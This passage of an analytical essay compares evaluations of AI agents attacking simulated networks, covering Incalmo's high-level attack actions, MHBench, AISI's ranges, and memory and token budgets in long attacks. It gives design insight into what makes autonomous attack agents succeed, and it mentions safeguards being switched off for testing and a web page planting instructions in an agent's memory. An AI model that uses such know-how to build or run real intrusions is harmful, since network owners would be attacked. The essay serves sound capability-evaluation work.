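Results from Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, suggest that long attacks do not depend mainly on planning. PentestGPT v2's results might suggest the opposite, because better tools gave it its largest gain on the XBOW benchmark but none on GOAD.

### Five actions in place of a command line

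In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first studied how existing agents failed on ten simulated networks. The most successful agent was a plain command-line loop with a prompt that a security expert helped write. On the two networks where it did best, 47–90% of its commands were irrelevant to any working attack, depending on the model and network, and 6–41% of the relevant ones contained mistakes.

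After breaking into a machine, this agent often sent each later command through the original flaw instead of setting up a stable connection, so every extra machine in the chain made the attack more fragile. The original PentestGPT gave up after at most six commands. It often made pointless attempts to erase its traces on the tester's own computer.

Incalmo replaces the command line with five actions.

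| Action | What the software does | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Runs standard scanners and reads their output | Machines, services and known flaws |
| Move to another machine | Looks for a suitable exploit or password and uses it | Access to the machine, or an error |
| Gain higher privileges | Looks for a suitable exploit on a machine it has already entered | Greater control, or an error |
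| Find information | Searches the usual folders | Passwords and important files |
| Copy data out | Works out a route back to the attacker's computer | Confirmation, or an error |

The model requests these actions in short Python functions, so one reply can scan several networks or copy data from dozens of machines. Fixed programs then carry out the actions. They share a database of everything found so far, a service that finds known routes to a given machine, and a server that keeps connections open. The model can also query the database and the route finder, so it doesn't need every scan result in its history.

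In the billing example, the model would request a scan, which would show a web server and a machine called Archive on the network. It would then request a move to Archive. If a known flaw or a password made the move possible, the software would set up the connection. Otherwise, the model would get an error and try another action. The model couldn't mistype a command or lose the connection through a clumsy workaround. It would also have far fewer ways to waste time, because none of the five actions would let it erase traces on its own computer.

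However, the model gets only the kinds of information the designers anticipated. A scan that lists services would probably not return the line on the staff website about old documents. A search of the usual folders might miss billing records the staff had filed under "ledgers". Fixed tools can therefore lose clues much as a planner's summariser can.

### What counts as success on 40 networks

To test Incalmo, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, including a replica of the network involved in the 2017 Equifax data breach, and generated the other 30 with a program. Each network has between 2 and 48 critical assets, which are either files to copy or machines to control. Incalmo and the command-line agent both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with five trials per network, each limited to 75 minutes.

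A system succeeded on a network if it acquired at least one critical asset in at least one of the five trials. Copying one database out of 48, once, was therefore enough. A stricter measure is the share of assets that a system acquired across all its trials:

coverage = |G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ G₃ ∪ G₄ ∪ G₅| / |A|

Here A is the set of all critical assets in the network, and Gₜ is the set that the system acquired in trial t. Coverage can reach 100% even if no single trial acquired every critical asset, because different trials may acquire different ones.

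| Result, with Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | Command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| Coverage of at least 50% | 21 | 0 |
| Coverage of 100% | 9 | 0 |

Incalmo also had higher coverage than the command-line agent on 37 networks. The other three must be the networks where Incalmo failed, and a tie there means neither system acquired anything.

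On the loosest measure, Incalmo's architecture residual is 85 percentage points, far more than any framework added to plain Codex on the XBOW benchmark. If only 100% coverage counts, the residual falls to 22.5 points. Later summaries sometimes make the experiment hard to recognise. Peng and colleagues still describe the ten networks of the original version, and Anthropic's *Cyber Toolkits* classes networks as fully or partially compromised. Reading "37 of 40" as 37 fully compromised networks would greatly overestimate Incalmo's performance.

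Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees, although a chart of the runs that acquired every asset goes up to 70 minutes. On the Equifax replica, Incalmo copied data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

The command-line agent may have been a weak baseline. Singer and colleagues did not test a maintained coding agent such as Claude Code, and expert prompts don't always help; Codex scored lower with security prompts. They also couldn't test OpenAI's reasoning models, because safeguards in the public service blocked the attacks. Still, a better plain agent would have had to succeed on 34 more networks to close the gap.

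### Which parts of Incalmo mattered

Singer and colleagues then ran Incalmo with ten models on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine of them. The small models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, together succeeded on nine networks, while larger models with a command line succeeded on only two. On the Equifax replica, Sonnet 4 with a command line copied a single file, whereas Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied every database.

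Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's high-level actions mattered more than model size. This is convincing for the models they tested, which came out in 2024 and 2025. But newer models can differ in more than size, so it doesn't follow that the actions would matter more than switching to a much newer model.

Another version replaced the five actions with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. It failed on all ten networks with all ten models, even though the models still had working exploits and could consult the database and the route finder for help with planning. They no longer had the software that combined small actions into large ones.

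Combining actions helps because it leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose moving to another machine takes five small actions, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A move then succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and three moves in a row succeed only 21% of the time. If one high-level action replaces those five and works 98% of the time, three moves in a row succeed 94% of the time. A model that notices its errors and tries again would do better than 21%, so the advantage should shrink as models get better at recovering.

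The version with 19 actions may also have been unusually awkward to use. Sonnet 4 succeeded on two of the same ten networks with an ordinary command line, so it did worse with the small actions than with no special tools. The actions restricted what the model could try but automated little of the work.

Removing the model's access to the database and the route finder reduced Incalmo's success less. Depending on the model, it succeeded on one to five fewer networks, although the programs that carried out the actions could still use both services. The paper's example compares GPT-4o mini, which succeeded on three networks without the services, with GPT-4o, which succeeded on eight when it had them. Some of that difference could come from the change of model.

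Even the full version of Incalmo made planning mistakes that a bigger library of exploits would not have prevented. The three networks where it failed with Sonnet 4 required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the model did not seem to account for the possibility that these could give different results. In other runs, it stopped after acquiring one asset, although the route finder could have shown it how to reach more.

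### The same networks without the toolkit

In June 2025, Anthropic reported results for six of its models on ten hand-designed networks. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partially compromised four. These totals seem to combine all six models' results, so even the best single model may have compromised fewer. Without Incalmo, the only success was Claude Sonnet 3.5 copying one file from one network.

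Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes a test without Incalmo. The models had an ordinary command line and the standard security tools in Kali Linux, and made five attempts on each of nine networks. At least one model acquired an asset on four of the networks, and none did on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier models on almost every measure, and acquired assets on a type of network where all the earlier models had failed.

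In January 2026, Anthropic published a detailed comparison for the Equifax replica.

| Model and tools | Result on the Equifax replica |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 with ordinary tools | Gave up before finding the target network |
| Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Copied data from all 48 databases |
| Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary tools | Succeeded in two of five trials |

It is unclear how much data Sonnet 4.5 copied. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Sonnet 4.5 could copy all the simulated personal information. The detailed comparison, however, lists only "2+" database files. That figure may cover only the part of the run shown. If it covers the whole run, Sonnet 3.5 got far more data with the toolkit than Sonnet 4.5 did without it.

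The table also leaves out Sonnet 4, which had already copied one file from the same network when Singer and colleagues tested it with a command line. The improvement from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 was therefore probably more gradual than it appears in the table.

A more serious omission is that Anthropic gives no scores for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo. It notes that the model could make no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks without the toolkit. We can therefore calculate only an upper limit for Incalmo's residual benefit. If Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on four of the nine networks (44%) with ordinary tools, Incalmo could add at most 56 percentage points, and it might add almost nothing.

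In the system card, Anthropic concludes that specialised harnesses become less necessary as models improve. The models' successes on four networks support this, but their failures on the other five suggest that such harnesses are still far from obsolete. Anthropic calls these failures evidence of a critical gap in the model's ability to carry out whole attacks mostly on its own.

### What Sonnet 4.5 had learned

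On the Equifax replica, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the web software, recalled a 2017 flaw in it without looking it up, and wrote code that exploited the flaw. It then used the first machine to reach databases it couldn't contact directly. Incalmo had done most of this technical work for Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic therefore suggests that the older model could already plan the attack but lacked the knowledge and technical skill to carry it out.

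That explanation probably overstates how well Sonnet 3.5 could plan. Choosing among five useful actions is much easier than deciding what to type at a blank command line. When it had only ordinary tools, Sonnet 3.5 explored its own computer, decided that the environment was too restricted, and stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that this was also a failure to adapt. Incalmo's short list of actions would have helped with this even if the model had known how to exploit every flaw.

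The explanation may also underestimate Sonnet 3.5's technical ability. Anthropic concludes from its comparison that Sonnet 3.5 could not write a working exploit at all, but the run with ordinary tools ended before the model could try.

Singer and colleagues ran a more informative test on three networks, including the Equifax replica. They replaced Incalmo's fixed programs with agents running on Sonnet 3.5, each limited to ten steps per action. The system failed on every network when all five programs were replaced, but it acquired assets on all three when only the program for moving between machines was replaced. This suggests Sonnet 3.5 could break into a machine when it had a specific target and reliable software for the rest of the attack. The agent may have used ready-made exploits, though, so the result doesn't show that it could write its own.

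Knowing about the flaw probably doesn't fully explain the difference for newer models either. In one of Singer and colleagues' logs, Sonnet 4 had already identified the same flaw in the web software, but its exploit code didn't work. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have improved as much by writing more accurate code as by knowing more about security.

This progress may be mostly limited to exploiting one famous flaw. The Equifax replica runs a vulnerable version of the same web software as the networks on which no model before Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded. A model that had learned to exploit that software reliably could do better on several of the nine networks without becoming much better at planning.

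Training in reasoning may be part of the explanation, but a thinking mode alone was not enough. Sonnet 3.5 had no thinking mode, while every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 has had one, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Sonnet 3.7 was the weakest model in the network tests that Anthropic published with Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4 succeeded on only three of the 40 MHBench networks using a command line.

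Anthropic had also worked specifically on Sonnet 4.5's security skills. Anthropic says in a post about the model that a small team improved its ability to find and repair flaws in code and to test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided training it in advanced exploitation, but testing simulated infrastructure is close to what the network tests require, so this work could account for part of the gain.

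Better coding and more security knowledge therefore seem a more likely explanation than reasoning alone. The causes are hard to separate because reinforcement learning on programming tasks can improve both a model's code and its reasoning. Running Sonnet 4.5 on these networks with thinking turned off would at least measure how much reasoning during the attack contributed, but Anthropic has not published such a test.

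### Tools built for the test networks

The same research team built Incalmo and the networks it attacked, which may have made Incalmo look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks. If the designers know which flaws a network contains and write a program for each, the model mostly has to call those programs in the right order.

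The results on the 30 computer-generated networks partly answer this objection. Incalmo with Sonnet 4 must have succeeded on at least 28 of these networks, because no model succeeded on more than nine of the ten hand-designed ones. It could therefore handle many arrangements of machines and routes that nobody had designed by hand.

But the generator used a limited set of known flaws and configuration mistakes, and Incalmo's library included exploits for known flaws. So the generated networks are a good test of whether the system can combine its tools in new ways, but not of whether it has the right tools for an unfamiliar network. Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo so that others can add actions and exploits, and it can use Metasploit, a large public collection of attack tools. However, they did not measure how well it does on flaws they had not chosen.

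The best outside evidence comes from the university network of about 8,000 machines, where Incalmo found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task graph, which left it stuck at the first stage of exploring the network.

Two other features of the test may have put Incalmo at a disadvantage. Singer and colleagues had found its route finder adequate for networks of hundreds of machines, not thousands. Incalmo also accepted only a list of what to test, while most of the other agents received full instructions. Its single failed run shows that its success on MHBench didn't automatically carry over to this test, but doesn't prove that high-level actions are useless on real networks.

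### Later results on the same networks

Nobody appears to have published a later comparison with and without Incalmo on these networks. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 used a different set of network challenges, and Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one without assistance, given up to 30 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 also describes custom-built network challenges. Neither set tests whether newer models would now succeed on the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 failed.

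Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report the closest later result in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They used CAI, an open-source security framework from Alias Robotics, to attack eight MHBench scenarios, some of them scaled down. In 60-minute sessions, the agent captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) and fully solved the small and medium-sized scenarios. Singer and colleagues had previously run CAI with Sonnet 4 on ten MHBench networks, and it succeeded on none of them.

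Newer models probably explain much of that improvement, but CAI and the scenarios had changed too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a smaller model from their own company, which captured no flags on MHBench. By contrast, small models did nearly as well as large ones with Incalmo, which suggests that CAI leaves more of the technical work to the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not run Incalmo or a plain coding agent on the same scenarios, so it is unclear how either would compare with the 41%.

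They did add an AI agent to defend the network, which Singer and colleagues had left out. With the most effective defence, the attacker's share of captured flags fell from 100% to zero in both a six-machine and a 30-machine scenario. Incalmo's fixed programs do nothing to avoid detection, so its results on undefended networks are weak evidence of how it would perform against such a defender.

More recent results are available from other ranges, but none of them tested models with Incalmo. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two purpose-built ranges. Performance rose as the models used more computation during an attack, with no sign of levelling off. Sonnet 4.5 might therefore have got further on some of the five networks with more computation, even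 without better tools.

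## Memory and token budgets in long multi-host attacks

More computation lets an agent keep going, but a long attack also depends on what the agent can still remember. Suppose the agent looking for the billing records finds a password in a file on the web server at step 12. The password belongs to an account called "reports" and works on only one machine, which accepts connections only from Archive. When the agent gains control of Archive at step 60, it has to recall the password, match it to the right account and machine, and connect through Archive. If an administrator has since changed the password, or the agent's session on Archive has dropped, it also has to notice that its information is out of date.

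In a long attack across several machines, an agent may need a password it found 100,000 tokens earlier, before reading dozens of scans, web pages and error messages. Short web challenges rarely create this problem, so high scores on the XBOW benchmark are little evidence that an agent can handle it. Attacks across several machines are therefore the hardest test of the claim that reasoning models make frameworks obsolete. Deng and colleagues class forgotten findings as Type B failures and expect the problem to outlast any particular model.

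### A review of 111 studies

The broadest support for that view comes from five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, who reviewed 111 experimental studies for the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. Markovic (2026) summarises their results in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. The reviewers divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to establishing a lasting presence on the network. Agents could often handle one stage, but they lost track of machines, accounts, passwords, sessions and routes when the attack moved to the next.

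Across the studies, agents repeatedly relied on old information or attached a correct fact to the wrong machine or account. They also accepted plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked, then passed the error on to other tools and agents. The reviewers attribute most failed moves between machines to an outdated picture of the network, with passwords or routes that no longer matched.

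The 31% success rate they cite for complete attacks in the PentestEval benchmark is weaker evidence of lost information than it looks. An agent that never forgot anything but completed each of seven stages 85% of the time would finish only 32% of its attacks. Ordinary mistakes within stages can therefore produce a low overall success rate, so descriptions of individual failures are better evidence of lost information.

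The studies date from 2025 and 2026, but the models in them can be older. Kong and colleagues' 2025 VulnBot paper, for example, used Llama 3.1, and Incalmo, which the review singles out as an exception for its strong results on networks, ran mainly on Sonnet 4. Few if any of the 111 studies can have used the models that did best in the long tests of late 2026. The review is good evidence that agents built on models up to about 2025 lost track between stages, but it doesn't show whether newer models still do.

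### Four ways to keep a password available

Designers have tried several remedies, and each one fails in its own way.

| Remedy | How the agent has the password at step 60 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Database of facts | Software stored it with its account and machine | The entry is missing, wrong or out of date |
| Selective recall | Software picks out the entry and adds it to the prompt | It picks the wrong entries |
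| Context compaction | The model copied it into a summary of the earlier history | The summary leaves it out |
| Larger token budget | The agent finds it again | The agent doesn't know what it has forgotten, or can't repeat the step |

PentestGPT v2 and Incalmo both keep a database, which PentestGPT v2 combines with selective recall. The San Bernardino reviewers want fuller database entries that record, before an agent tries a password, where it came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on, when it expires and how the agent may check it. Such entries would help with the outdated and misfiled information they often found.

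Like Incalmo's fixed tools, a database can lose clues its designers didn't anticipate. It also keeps any bad information stored in it. One study in the review found that an attacker's web page could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they carried over into later sessions and other sites.

Context compaction replaces the earlier history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. It needs no knowledge of hacking, and general coding agents such as Claude Code already do it automatically. It also makes a very large token budget usable.

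Unlike the model's input limit, a token budget counts everything the model reads and writes during the whole run. In a plain loop, the model rereads its history on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, then n turns use about

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With an input limit of 200,000 tokens, the history is full after 200 turns, when the agent has used about 20 million tokens. If nothing shortens the history, the run ends there, and the remaining 80 million tokens of a 100-million-token budget are useless.

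Suppose instead that the software compacts the history whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, and that each summary is 10,000 tokens long. The same budget then lasts for about 1,400 turns, with 11 compactions. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 57% chance of surviving all 11. Real summaries are less random. The model will probably keep a detail that looks important, such as a password, in every summary, but it may drop one that looks useless, such as the line about Archive on the staff website, at the first compaction.

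A large token budget can make up for such losses. If finding the password again takes 30 turns, an agent with 1,400 turns can lose it several times and still have most of its turns left. Extra tokens can therefore partly replace a database, as long as the agent detects that something is missing and can safely repeat its steps. On a real network, repeating them might set off an alarm or lock an account.

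### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published the most demanding tests of this approach. Its main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network with a working route that experts placed in advance. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

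The agent in AISI's long tests has no hacking-specific planner. It uses a plain tool loop, often called a reason-and-act loop, with Kali Linux and some added security tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the software compacts the history when it passes 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest input limit among the models in the paper's main experiment. On The Last Ones, each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The agent was told if it completed the task but received no signals about partial progress.

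In AISI's earlier study of seven models, newer models improved results more than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. These comparisons are rough because the steps vary in difficulty, but the gap is large. The best single run completed 22 steps.

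Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish. The table combines The Decoder's figures with one for GPT-5.5 from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three completions to six may be due to chance. If both versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur more than a third of the time. However, results on Cooling Tower also improved, which makes a real improvement more likely.

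Even three completions suggest that plain agents don't always get lost between stages. To finish a 32-step chain 60% of the time, an agent needs an average success rate of about 98% per step, after any retries. An agent that regularly confused its passwords or forgot its routes would be unlikely to reach that rate. The first version of Mythos got stuck on Cooling Tower, but AISI reports that this happened in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure doesn't show whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

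The ranges also have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, as AISI notes. An agent that has lost a password can therefore go back and look for it as often as its budget allows. The planted route also guarantees that every step has a solution. Success on The Last Ones is at least as much evidence that an agent can recover lost information as that it can retain it.

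### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much a larger token budget can improve a simple agent's performance on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. Their results show where more tokens stopped making a difference, but not how many tokens a good memory component would save, because they ran no specialised framework.

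To decide whether a model was still improving at the largest budget B, they calculated

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y(B) is the average score with budget B. The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the improvement continued at the rate of the last doubling. They treat a model as having levelled off if g is below one point.

By this rule, all ten models tested on 71 CTF challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The rule is lenient, though, because a model passes if the last doubling of its token budget added just 0.3 points, or about a tenth of one step on The Last Ones. An operator could therefore pay twice as much to run a model that is "still improving" and gain almost nothing.

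Only the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later version of Mythos, levelled off on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 probably reached a point it couldn't get past at any budget, whereas Mythos probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack. AISI had earlier found that the first version of Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens. The later version may get as far as it can with fewer tokens, but with five runs per model, the levelling off could also be luck.

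Both cases point to limits on how far extra tokens can replace structure. Sonnet 4.5 would need something a larger budget can't supply, such as a skill or a reliable tool. Software can provide this, as Incalmo does with its ready-made actions. The newer Mythos still failed some runs after its progress had stopped. If the cause was a wrong belief repeated in each summary, more tokens would only have let it act on that belief for longer, and an independent record of facts might have helped. But the averages don't show why those runs stalled, so other explanations fit equally well.

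On the other five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared their large budgets with those other researchers typically use. The budget increases vary greatly, so the last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
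| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column suggests that TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro behave differently, although McFadyen and colleagues group them as programming tests on which larger budgets bring little. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because the budget grew by little more than a third. Adjusted for the size of that increase, the gain is almost as large as FrontierMath's. This agrees with the paper's finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro does seem to have levelled off. TerminalBench is the closest of the five to hacking, since the agent works at a command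 line and has to deal with the results of its earlier actions.

How an operator divides the tokens between runs also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total. Splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the agent changes an environment that persists from one turn to the next. A fresh run on such a task has to redo everything the previous one achieved. The comparison did not include the hacking tests, but a long attack on a network is an extreme case of such a task. A second attempt starts without the passwords or sessions the first one obtained, so it is worth keeping the first attempt's history, even as a summary.

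On the CTF challenges, newer models also solved more tasks, especially hard ones, that earlier models couldn't solve reliably at any budget. They succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A study that gives every model a small budget could miss much of what a newer model can do, which is another reason to give a framework and a plain agent the same budget.

### Zero Energy

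In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

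| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

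Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work. The network had automated security controls, but no team was watching it or responding. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

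The extra access weakens the result as evidence that the models can break in from outside. It matters less for the question of memory, because the models still had to find their own way through the network after the first step. The length of that path is a more serious uncertainty, because no route was planted and so there is no fixed list of steps to count. A model could spend 15 hours moving from machine to machine, which would severely test whether it could keep track of passwords and routes. It could also spend 14 hours researching one unknown flaw and one hour using it, which would mainly test its research skill. The models' hypotheses and home-made tools suggest that research took up a good part of the time.

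It is also uncertain how plain the agent was. The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the models and the main conditions but not the scaffold. AISI's earlier range tests used the reason-and-act loop, so this one probably did too. A run of 15 or 40 hours almost certainly produced more text than a model can read at once, so the agent must have had compaction or some other way to carry its findings forward.

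Changing the model made a large difference, whatever the scaffold was. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in July, failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, but a framework would have to be exceptionally good to improve the older model as much.

### Whether compaction is a memory framework

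A defender of Deng and colleagues could reply that these agents aren't plain. Compaction closely resembles VulnBot's summaries between phases, which count as part of a specialised framework. The added security tools could also store information. Metasploit, for instance, can keep a database of machines and passwords and a list of open sessions, so an agent that uses it has a memory component even if its designers don't call it one.

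This reply is partly right, because no current model can hold a 100-million-token attack in its input, so every agent that attempts one needs memory outside the model. Deng and colleagues predicted that an agent would need something more reliable than a conversation that keeps getting longer, and on long runs they have been right.

But compaction is a much weaker structure than the one they built, with no fields for passwords, no graph of the network and no rule about which facts matter. The model selects what to keep, so the summaries should improve as models do, while a fixed database schema would not. Compaction also works the same way for repairing software as for attacking a network. For this debate, an agent with compaction and standard tools is therefore still a general agent, and that setup was enough for Mythos on The Last Ones.

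Two other tests from 2026 suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. One is reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts at separate network-attack tasks but only 27% of attempts at long, multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% and 59% respectively, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

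The San Bernardino review found the same pattern, mostly in far older models. The gap is much smaller for the newer of the two models here. Forgetting may not explain the gap that remains, because the long scenarios could contain harder steps. They might also require avoiding detection, a skill on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as its predecessor.

The consultancy Booz Allen reports stronger evidence that additional software helps. In its tests on a realistic network, Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to take control without a stolen password. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th of 18 models. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the result as undercutting the whole ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models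 in isolation understates the risk, and that tests should measure the model together with its harness, tools and freedom to act.

This is a good reason not to dismiss harnesses for mid-ranking models. It is weaker evidence about memory, because an attack harness may help mostly by supplying working tools, as Incalmo did for small models. It also doesn't show how much a model like Mythos would gain from the same harness.

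The Astra models succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so a database could not have raised their success rate, though it could have saved some of the 15 hours or the $168. The newer Mythos failed four runs in ten on The Last Ones, which leaves room for improvement. AISI or another laboratory could measure any improvement by running the same model, with the same tools and token budget, in three versions: with compaction alone, with compaction and a file for the agent's own notes, and with a full database and selective recall. They could count completions and record how often each agent correctly reused a password or route it had found several compactions earlier.

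Even if the database didn't help, it might still do so on a defended network, where logging in with an old password could expose the agent. The San Bernardino reviewers recommend that evaluations track account lockouts, service disruption, and the signals that monitoring tools pick up, so such mistakes would count against the agent. According to The Decoder, AISI was already building ranges with active defences when it published the second set of Mythos results.
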